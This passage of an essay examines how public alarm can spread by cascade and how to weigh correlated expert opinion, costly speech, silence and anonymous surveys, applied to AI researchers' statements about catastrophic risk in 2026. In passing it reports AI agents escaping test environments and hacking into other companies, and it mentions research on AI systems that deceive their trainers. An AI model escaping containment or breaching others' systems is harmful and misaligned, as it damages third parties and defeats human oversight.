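| Worried experts became bolder | 40% throughout | From 0.5% to 25% | 0 |
| More experts became worried | From 0.8% to 40% | 25% throughout | 0 |
| Unworried experts joined in | 0.8% throughout | 25% throughout | From 0 to 9.9% |

Suppose the number of experts publicly sounding the alarm rises from 20 to 1,000. A newspaper could truthfully report a fiftyfold increase in each of three cases. If worried experts became more willing to speak, 4,000 of them were worried all along. If more experts became worried, their number grew from 80 to 4,000. If unworried experts joined in, the same 80 were worried throughout, and 980 of the 1,000 voices came from experts who were not worried.

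A listener who is sure that nobody is pretending can set a minimum on how many people are worried. If 1,000 of 10,000 experts voice alarm and all of them mean it, at least 10% are worried. The listener can't set a maximum without knowing something about how likely worried experts are to speak. If unworried people are as likely to voice alarm as worried people, the number of voices is no evidence of worry, however large it is. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a hundred people saying that Love Canal is harmless, joined by a spokesman for the chemical manufacturers with data that support them. Most listeners would discount his data, because he would be there whatever he believed. They might even suspect a cover-up and become more worried.

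The statement "Pacing the Frontier" provides a real share to put into the formula. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count that compares the signatures with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or roughly 4% overall. Assuming every signer was sincere, about 17% of the staff agreed with the statement if a quarter of those who agreed signed it, and about 83% agreed if only one in twenty of them signed.

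The fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google could reflect different opinions, or signing may have been easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed. It is also unclear whether the people who signed were worried. Mowshowitz admires the wording because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. In akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list of signatories and their comments, one Anthropic employee writes that he does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.

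### Why a thousand voices may be worth three

Suppose we know that all 1,100 people in a crowd sincerely believe a danger is serious. Their agreement would be overwhelming evidence if each had investigated separately. But experts in one field tend to read the same papers, train in the same departments and talk to each other, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula estimates how much this matters. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a dam will fail this year, and each misses the truth by a random error. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error, a measure of how large it typically is. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average of the n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the variance of the average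 is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because the shared part of the error never cancels. A group of k independent experts would do equally well if

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that as a crowd grows, the number of independent opinions it is worth, k, approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors.

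| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,100 | 92 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 1,100 signatures give about as much evidence as three independent opinions, and so do the first 100. Nobody has measured the correlation among signers of an open letter, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but not an extreme one. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales, and the average correlation among their forecasts was 0.60. It also cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling.

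Those figures should not go straight into the formula, because they are correlations between judgments and the formula needs correlations between errors. Experts also agree when they are right. Suppose each forecaster's estimate is the truth plus an unrelated error, and the errors vary as much as the truth does from one case to the next. Any two forecasters' estimates will then have a correlation of 0.5 because both track the truth. With ρ at 0.5, the formula would count a thousand forecasters as equivalent to only two independent experts, yet the average of their estimates would be almost perfect.

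The formula overstates how many independent experts a group is worth when its members all lean the same way, because it assumes that their errors average out to zero. Members might share a bias in an industry where everyone's salary depends on the product being safe, or in a campaign where everyone's depends on its being dangerous. The formula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. If the 1,100 people belonged to eleven separate groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, they would be worth about 36 independent experts instead of three. Broomell and Budescu describe a related finding by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who think differently from the rest can improve a group more than adding the most accurate individuals. Finally, the formula applies to numerical estimates, whereas a signature shows agreement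 with a statement someone else wrote.

Discounting dependent opinions is sometimes the wrong way to combine them. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, found that shared evidence among experts can have surprising effects. Suppose two engineers start with no view about the dam. Both read the same old survey, which favors "sound" by 4 to 1. Each then runs a separate test, and each test favors "failing" by 3 to 1. Both engineers report that the dam is probably sound, at odds of 4 to 3. But pooling their evidence means counting the shared survey once and including both tests, which gives odds of 9 to 4 that the dam is failing.

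In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller offers a rougher guide for cases where nobody can estimate a correlation. He argues that agreement among researchers is a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thinks this is likely if the researchers share standards of evidence, come from varied social backgrounds, and have several different kinds of evidence pointing the same way. His example of a consensus that fails this test is a 1956 report by the American National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about what doses were safe, but they agreed to hide this. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader in 1956 therefore couldn't have judged how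 far they agreed by counting the names on the report.

### Speech that costs something

What one person says is evidence of worry to the extent that a worried person is more likely than an unworried one to say it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an expert is worried. The table uses invented figures to show how that estimate should change after the expert speaks or stays silent.

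| Speaking about the danger is | Worried experts who speak | Unworried experts who speak | Chance she is worried if she speaks | Chance she is worried if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |
| Neither punished nor rewarded | 80% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Rewarded | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |

When people lose jobs or friends for voicing alarm, few unworried people do it, so those who speak are probably sincere. When voicing alarm wins approval, many unworried people join in, so a refusal to join in is much stronger evidence of what a person believes than an expression of alarm is. In the alarmed town, one neighbor's refusal to sign the petition is stronger evidence than several signatures.

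Sincere people can still be wrong, and heavy penalties for speaking out may select the people who are most wrong. Among 10,000 experts who estimate a danger imperfectly, some will overestimate it badly by chance, and they have the strongest reason to resign and warn the public. One resignation from a staff of 10,000 is good evidence that the person is worried, but weak evidence about the danger unless the person also reveals facts that others can check. Speaking out may also be less of a sacrifice than it looks, because someone who loses colleagues may gain new admirers.

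A warning doesn't become more credible because more people see it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three people who resigned from AI companies and posted warnings. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September, drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than the others. Each of them gave up a job, which is the same evidence of sincerity however many people read about it.

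### Silence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that "nobody has shown that it's dangerous, so it's safe" is legitimate reasoning in principle, although logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy. They consider the textbook examples weak arguments. The strength of such an argument depends on whether anyone has looked for the danger and whether they would have reported it if they had found it.

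Suppose ten engineers have inspected a dam and none has reported a fault. If each had an 80% chance of noticing a real fault and a 90% chance of reporting one they noticed, the chance that all ten would miss it or keep quiet is about three in a million. Their silence is strong evidence that the dam is sound. Now suppose the owner fires people who cause trouble, so an engineer who notices a fault reports it only 5% of the time. All ten would then be silent about a failing dam two times in three, and a listener who started with even odds should still think there is a 40% chance that the dam is failing. If no engineer has ever inspected the dam, the lack of reports should leave the listener at even odds.

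This assumes that each engineer decides separately whether to speak. If they all work for the same owner, one memo can silence all ten, as asbestos makers tried to silence everyone who knew of its dangers. Silence under pressure can also hide a serious danger from people who would act on it. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a society where people who call global warming a grave problem are treated as fanatics, which delays the growth of a movement large enough to do something about it.

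Some people change jobs to escape such pressure. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg recounts. His departure suggests that some people who stayed and said nothing may also have been worried, but it doesn't show how many.

### Telling a cascade from a response to evidence

Concern that spreads by cascade can produce the same headlines as concern that responds to evidence, but the two differ in other ways that researchers can check.

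People who respond to evidence should become more worried after accidents, measurements and near misses, even those that get little publicity, whereas people caught in a cascade should become more worried after media coverage, even if nothing has happened. Since accidents attract coverage, the two explanations are easiest to distinguish when one occurs without the other, as with a serious incident on a busy news day or a frightening film released in a year without accidents. Kuran and Sunstein use a version of this test when they argue that American opinion on second-hand smoke and the ozone layer changed much faster than the scientific evidence accumulated. This suggests a cascade, but the public can quickly learn what scientists took years to find out, so a sudden change of opinion may be a late response to good evidence.

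Concern that closely follows an incident may not have been caused by it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Some of the signers' comments mention the incident, but the statement doesn't, and its organizers had probably started work before the news.

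Another check is whether concern fades when the coverage does. If people stop worrying about the dam once the newspaper stops covering it, although nobody has repaired it, their worry depended on the coverage. The dam may still be dangerous, because people forget real dangers too. Lasting concern can also be unfounded. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a belief left behind by a cascade can persist after the evidence no longer supports it, because anyone who comes to doubt it would become unpopular and change little by saying so. In their informal survey at the University of Chicago, about two decades after Love Canal, law students ranked abandoned waste sites high on a long list of social risks.

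Kuran and Sunstein think experience eventually stops some cascades, and they imagine a man who accidentally drinks a glass of water from Love Canal and stays healthy. Such an experience can test for a danger that acts quickly, but it is unreliable for a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years and could falsely reassure people.

Anonymous surveys are the best way to tell the three histories of the 10,000 experts apart. If worried experts became bolder, an anonymous survey would have found 40% worried in both years. If more experts became worried, it would have found 0.8% worried in the first year and 40% in the second. If unworried experts joined in the alarm, it would have found 0.8% worried in both years, far below the 10% who were speaking out by the second. So when public alarm rises but the worry reported in anonymous surveys doesn't, people are changing what they say rather than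 what they think.

Anonymous surveys have to be done before people reach a common view through discussion under social pressure. Kuran and Sunstein criticize the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polling" on this point. His participants discuss an issue for several days and then answer in private. If they held back during the discussion, their private answers will reflect the censored arguments they heard. Anonymous surveys also can't distinguish an informational cascade from a response to evidence, because private worry rises in both.

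Researchers have to ask people why they are worried to see whether their reasons rest on anything besides other people's worry. Barbara Quimby, a Love Canal resident who wept in front of television cameras, had not tested any water. Kuran and Sunstein say that her fears came entirely from acquaintances and news reports, and that such a belief can be as deeply held as any other. By contrast, among the comments that akrolsmir copied, an Anthropic employee who leads the training of its base models writes that the models do more of the work themselves every month. A vice president at Meta cites her own team's tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. An OpenAI employee relies partly on the fact that many experts consider an "intelligence explosion" plausible within two years, which supports the worry only if those experts have reasons for their view.

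Failing this test doesn't make a person foolish. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it, and they are right to trust doctors. Such trust is sound when it traces back to several people who examined the danger independently. Comments on an open letter are also a poor sample, since only 70 of the 1,134 signers on that day's list left one, and they presumably had the most to say.

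### Why "it's only a cascade" refutes nothing

Suppose alarm about the dam fails all these tests. The residents became worried after news coverage, calmed down when it stopped, told an anonymous survey that they had never really been afraid, and could give no reason for their alarm except that everyone was saying the dam was dangerous. A skeptic concludes that the dam is safe.

Someone who discovers that public alarm came from a cascade should discount the alarm, but not treat it as evidence of safety. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a dam is failing, and raises this to 90% after a thousand residents tell her it is. She then learns that they were all repeating a woman in the bakery who had no information. She should return to 20%, because the residents' claims are no evidence either way. If she goes down to 1%, she is treating an unfounded claim that the dam is failing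 as a reason to think it sound. If the woman in the bakery had a real hint that favored "failing" by 2 to 1, the right answer is 33%, regardless of how many people repeated it.

The charge does matter when nothing else supports a claim. Most specific predictions of disaster are unlikely before there is evidence for them, so a claim that rests only on its popularity will usually fall back to a low probability once people discover how it spread. As Miller puts it, such an agreement would probably have formed whether or not the claim was true. But the low probability comes from the lack of evidence, so the skeptic still has to check whether there is any.

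In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies the idea of cascades very broadly, describing the news media, politicians, activists, professors and startup founders as availability entrepreneurs. He calls the original article the most important paper he has come across in twenty years, and jokes that his own post is an attempt to start a cascade about cascades. He also accepts that a topic may be important or trivial whether it sets off a huge cascade, a small one or none. If nearly every widely held opinion spreads through cascades, then showing that a particular opinion did so doesn't distinguish it from the true ones.

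Public calm can also be poor evidence about a risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser note that the availability heuristic can lead people to inaction as well as action, because a danger that nobody can picture seems unlikely. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the same people with the same facts can end up frightened or untroubled depending on the first reports. If those reports describe minor contamination, anyone who sounds the alarm looks foolish and others learn to keep quiet. In another of their examples, women who report rape on a campus are treated as promiscuous complainers, so fewer women report it, rape seems rarer, and the next victim has even more reason to say nothing. British officials similarly reassured each other about mad cow disease for years.

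A skeptic who dismisses a frightened town as the victim of a cascade has to explain why his own lack of concern isn't the product of one, since he probably picked it up from people he trusts and would lose some of their respect by giving it up. He may have a good reason to be calm, such as knowing that most earth dams with wet patches last for decades. That reason would be just as strong if every frightened person in town had independently concluded that the dam was unsafe.

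## What AI researchers say in public and in private

In September 2026 many people concluded that a large number of AI researchers had long feared their technology would end in catastrophe, had kept quiet because speaking out would have hurt them, and had then spoken up within days of each other. The rival account is that most researchers never had this fear, and that those who did had been saying so for almost twenty years to a public that wasn't listening.

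If the first account is right, anonymous surveys from the quiet years should show much more worry than researchers voiced in public, and the people who spoke in 2026 should have said little before. If the second is right, those surveys should show little worry, and the people who spoke should have been voicing theirs publicly for years.

The evidence is mixed, partly because "AI researchers" covers two groups. More than 160,000 people wrote or co-wrote AI papers posted on the main preprint site between 2020 and early 2024. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced systems, employ roughly 28,000 people, if the 1,134 who had signed the July 2026 staff letter were about 4% of their staff. The surveys mostly reached the larger group, although the argument in September was mostly about lab staff.

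### What it cost to speak

For years, the main risk in voicing fears about AI was ridicule. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. A student who disagreed risked seeming to confuse engineering with science fiction. Some people still find such fears hard to take seriously. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke grants that the recent behavior of AI agents seems to bear out some of the early warnings, but says the idea still strikes him as too silly to believe.

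The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) was an attempt to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks from AI, which its introduction acknowledges can be difficult. The Center therefore asked signers to agree to only one sentence, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, it was hard to dismiss an employee of those companies as a crank for raising the subject.

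Employers can still make trouble for staff who speak publicly. Companies commonly forbid employees to talk to reporters without permission, and lab researchers who post about risk usually say they are writing in a personal capacity. The news site Zeteo collected posts that nine AI researchers and executives wrote in the week of the September 2026 resignation. One of them, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, wondered in his post whether it would get him into more trouble.

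In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

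These terms kept critics quiet and also barred anyone from mentioning the agreement, so a researcher who heard no complaints from former colleagues could not tell whether they were content or bound to silence.

A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies in an open letter to stop such practices. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is about the best evidence that fear of an employer kept some worried people from speaking openly, though it concerns only a few.

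Shares also make it expensive to leave. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the argument in September 2026, left after four months and lost his, while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a warning that damaged the whole industry would have cost him money there too. Most earlier researchers who quit over safety had presumably kept their stock. Coxon's loss makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising Anthropic's valuation.

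Quitting and speaking are separate decisions, though. Several of his colleagues agreed with him publicly and kept their jobs, at least that week.

A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Coxon, who worked on the early stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would probably not have qualified. The law also doesn't protect a social media post giving a personal estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing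 everyone, because the estimate is not a specific danger in the law's sense and the post is not a report to an authority.

Legal protection doesn't remove the personal risk of going first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge, in which researchers at the leading American and Chinese labs would promise to walk out, but only once enough others had made the same promise. Pledgers would get a warning when the pledge was close to taking effect, so that they could make plans. In the terms of Kuran's model, each person could state a threshold and wait. The proposal acknowledges that Chinese researchers might be less willing or able to join. Its first step is a survey, since nobody knows how many researchers would take the pledge.

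### What researchers answer anonymously

In 2023, the research organization AI Impacts ran the most quoted survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The gap between the two figures shows how divided the researchers were. At least half gave 5% or less, and if that half averaged 2%, the others must have averaged about 30%.

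AI Impacts got a median of 5% from similar questions in 2016 and 2022. Anonymous opinion therefore seems to have stayed about the same for seven years, while public talk of extinction went from rare to common. In the formula for who speaks, the share of worried people barely changed and their willingness to speak rose, as the first account predicts.

But someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% thinks it probably won't happen. In the same 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought AI that could outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, though about half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers, then, thought a catastrophe was possible but seldom mentioned it, and few expected one.

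Critics have attacked both the survey's questions and its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, who declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected doom. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it because no question specified how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others objected that AI Impacts takes money from donors who regard AI as a threat to human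 survival.

Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that surveys should ask many things but that at least one should ask about extinction. She also said she had written one of the best summaries of the case against expecting it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that every respondent answered two questions about extinction or similar outcomes, drawn from four different wordings. Three of the wordings got a median of 5% and the fourth got 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one slanted question. It may still depend on the fact that all four wordings name extinction or something close to it. Reading about extinction makes it easier to picture, and some respondents who typed "5" may have meant only that they couldn't rule it out.

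*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a group at University College London, avoided this problem by asking a question that named no danger, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The group invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and used 4,260 of the replies. They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe, was named by 3.4%, or about 126 people.

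The figure doesn't show that 97% of researchers think existential risk is imaginary, though a reader could easily take it that way, since O'Donovan and colleagues offer it as a corrective to the attention that the risk gets. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people in a town below a dam what worries them most. Three might say the dam, and the rest their rent, health or children. If she then asks how likely the dam is to fail in their lifetime, half might say 5% or more. Both results would be accurate, because a person can think a disaster possible and still worry more about something that happens every month.

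Related answers also went into other categories. Worries about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values (called *alignment* in the field) had their own category, with 4.0%. Adding the answers about superintelligent systems, unspecified safety and human disempowerment brings the total to 12%. This is an upper bound, since the coders could put one answer into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because of these related answers, though she still regards these fears as a small part of the picture.

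The availability heuristic probably affected this survey too. People answer an open-ended question with whatever comes to mind first, and in an election year with fake images all over the internet, misinformation came to mind easily.

Another result from the London survey is harder to reconcile with the idea that most researchers secretly expect a catastrophe. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of the researchers said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. People who expected a catastrophe would be unlikely to give those answers in a survey that didn't publish their names. Researchers in companies were also more likely than others to think the public worries too much.

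Most of the people invited to each survey did not respond. The London group reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts, which has criticized the group's methods, puts the rate at 4%, which is about the rate if only the replies the group used are counted. About one in seven of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey. People who reply may care more about the subject than those who don't, and that can make a large difference to the results. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had used, its average estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average.

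More recent surveys used different questions and smaller samples. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about AI safety researchers' arguments were the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who hear them, or perhaps only worried people seek them out. Either way, many unconcerned researchers had never thought much about the subject, so they were not hiding a fear.

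*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on the likelihood of 24 risks. They estimated that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The definition of catastrophic included $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so these estimates are weak evidence about extinction. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. This helps a group settle on a judgment, but it also lets people copy each other, which an anonymous survey should prevent.

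| Survey | When people answered | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 | Chance that AI causes extinction or something similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 3,718 | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | By early 2025 | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
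| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |

All four came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. That November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. They may want a slowdown because of jobs or weapons as well as extinction.

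None of this measures opinion inside the frontier labs. Of those who answered the London survey, 77% worked at universities or research institutes and the other 23% worked for companies and governments around the world, so fear among a few hundred people at Anthropic would hardly have changed the results.

### Who spoke, and when

The first famous disclosure reflected a recent change of mind rather than a long-hidden opinion. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had long thought AI as capable as people was decades away, but no longer thought so. He wanted to speak without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted responsibly. His employer may have held him back for a few weeks or months, but he had little to disclose before he changed his mind. He has since put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

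The departures from OpenAI in May 2024 are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling future systems, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the same week after long disputes over priorities. His farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, but within weeks he had started a rival company devoted to safety. He may have meant what he wrote or been polite. An outsider who read only the message could have concluded that he wasn't worried.

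By 2025 some people outside the companies had begun to criticize the silence. That September, two writers on the forum LessWrong published *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addressed to people who had joined AI companies to make the technology safer. They said many of these people privately thought the race between companies was unacceptably likely to end in disaster and would prefer a ban on building AI that matches or exceeds people. They urged them to say so publicly, even if they stayed in their jobs. The writers were accusing them of preference falsification in almost Kuran's terms, though their evidence was what they had heard from people they knew.

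In July 2026, the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would accelerate beyond anyone's power to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter's website lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signers. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

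Most of the employees who signed risked very little, because they were agreeing with their employers. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted the next day that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. But about 96% of staff didn't sign, and if signing was safe, that is mild evidence that many of them weren't especially worried, or at least didn't like signing petitions.

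John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He was treating the statement as a public signal, like the engineer's speech at the town meeting.

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, having worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, many researchers like him had already voiced such fears in public, but he had not. He wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that can improve itself, and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but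 chose sensible-sounding words for the press.

Two senior colleagues publicly backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, perhaps within a few years. In his view, they continue because of commercial incentives and because each believes its rivals would be less careful. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this had been the intent of the July letter.

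That last remark is the most useful for testing the first account. The July signers asked the government to support the development of tools. If Marks is right about their intent, many of them wanted something stronger than what they signed, which is the mild kind of preference falsification that Kuran and Sunstein describe. He can speak for himself and the people he talks to, but nobody has polled the other 1,300 signers.

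### Was it a preference cascade?

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that week that a preference cascade was already under way, with people finally admitting they thought AI might well kill everyone, and that Coxon had turned it into an avalanche. Zeteo's editors made a similar point more critically, writing that lab employees had agreed with Coxon as if they had long known of the danger and had been "holding it in", and asking what had taken everyone so long.

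Some of the evidence fits preference falsification. Coxon seems to have been afraid for some time before he said so. The six anonymous signers of 2024, and perhaps Kirsch, worried about how their employers would react. The burst of replies within three days of the resignation suggests that people found it easier to speak once others had.

The order in which people spoke also looks like a series of thresholds being crossed, with each group finding it easier to speak because others already had. Hinton was 75, famous and retired when he began his warnings. Next came former OpenAI employees, some of whom still had shares at stake. More than a thousand current employees then spoke with their employers' approval, and after them other current employees used the words "kill all humans" in warnings their employers had not approved.

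But the same order would appear if the evidence had grown stronger each year. Researchers in September 2026 were reacting to common events as well as to each other. The summer's break-ins had shaken people in several companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called the race toward self-improving AI risky and favored a slower pace. Some of those who spoke up that week would have done so without Coxon.

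The bigger difficulty is that the view was never very well hidden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of AI safety, was publishing papers by 2008 on how superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Goedecke points out that researchers have discussed the subject for so long that they have a shorthand, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the risk. The heads of the three leading labs signed the extinction statement in 2023. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), Amodei had told Axios reporters a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is higher than the minimum Hubinger gave. Hubinger had been publishing since 2019 on AI systems that might deceive the people training them. Several of the others on Zeteo's list of nine also had safety jobs or a record of writing about the risks.

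Suppose the retired engineer had spent twenty years writing about the dam in a newsletter that only other engineers read. The town would be astonished when she spoke at the meeting, and some residents would accuse her of having hidden what she knew. But they would be surprised because they hadn't read the newsletter, not because she had been unwilling to speak. Most of what changed in September 2026 was similar, when a view known to specialists became common knowledge among people who had never heard of those specialists.

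So the label fits a smaller event than the one Mowshowitz described. At a few companies, some ordinary employees who had said little began to say a lot, and the example of others probably helped. In anonymous answers from the wider profession, many researchers thought catastrophe possible and a minority thought it fairly likely, but there was no hidden majority that was alarmed. Kuran's East Europeans had been hiding views that their rulers would have punished, whereas most of the leading names in this story were repeating views they had already stated, and some of them were themselves in charge.

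Coxon's charge against executives is a separate matter, because people can state a view openly and still tone it down. "A 25% chance of going really badly" sounds milder than "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", even if the speaker has the same future in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offers some independent evidence of this. Its reporters say they ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that AI's builders speak more carefully in public than in private. However, the usual answer is that someone will use AI to make a deadly pathogen. That is a fear of people misusing AI, whereas Coxon fears that AI will slip out of human control. Five company heads had recently signed a public letter about the pathogen risk, so on this subject their private and public statements agree. Leaders also choose their words for an audience when they talk to a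 reporter, even off the record.

### Pressure to sound alarmed

Pressure can run the other way in a company that people join because they think AI is dangerous. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have always presented their company as the more careful one. Fear of AI is part of its reason for existing, so a new employee who finds that fear exaggerated may not want to be known for saying so, like the shopkeeper who didn't want to be known for refusing the petition.

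Marks reported that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen unreleased models and the results of internal tests. They may also have been worried before they joined, and chosen the company early on because it was safety-minded. Perhaps the company promotes people who share its founders' outlook, or perhaps junior staff are just as worried but feel less free to admit it. Only the first explanation makes the pattern evidence about the danger. If junior staff take their opinions from senior staff, concern throughout the company may derive from what a few founders concluded years ago.

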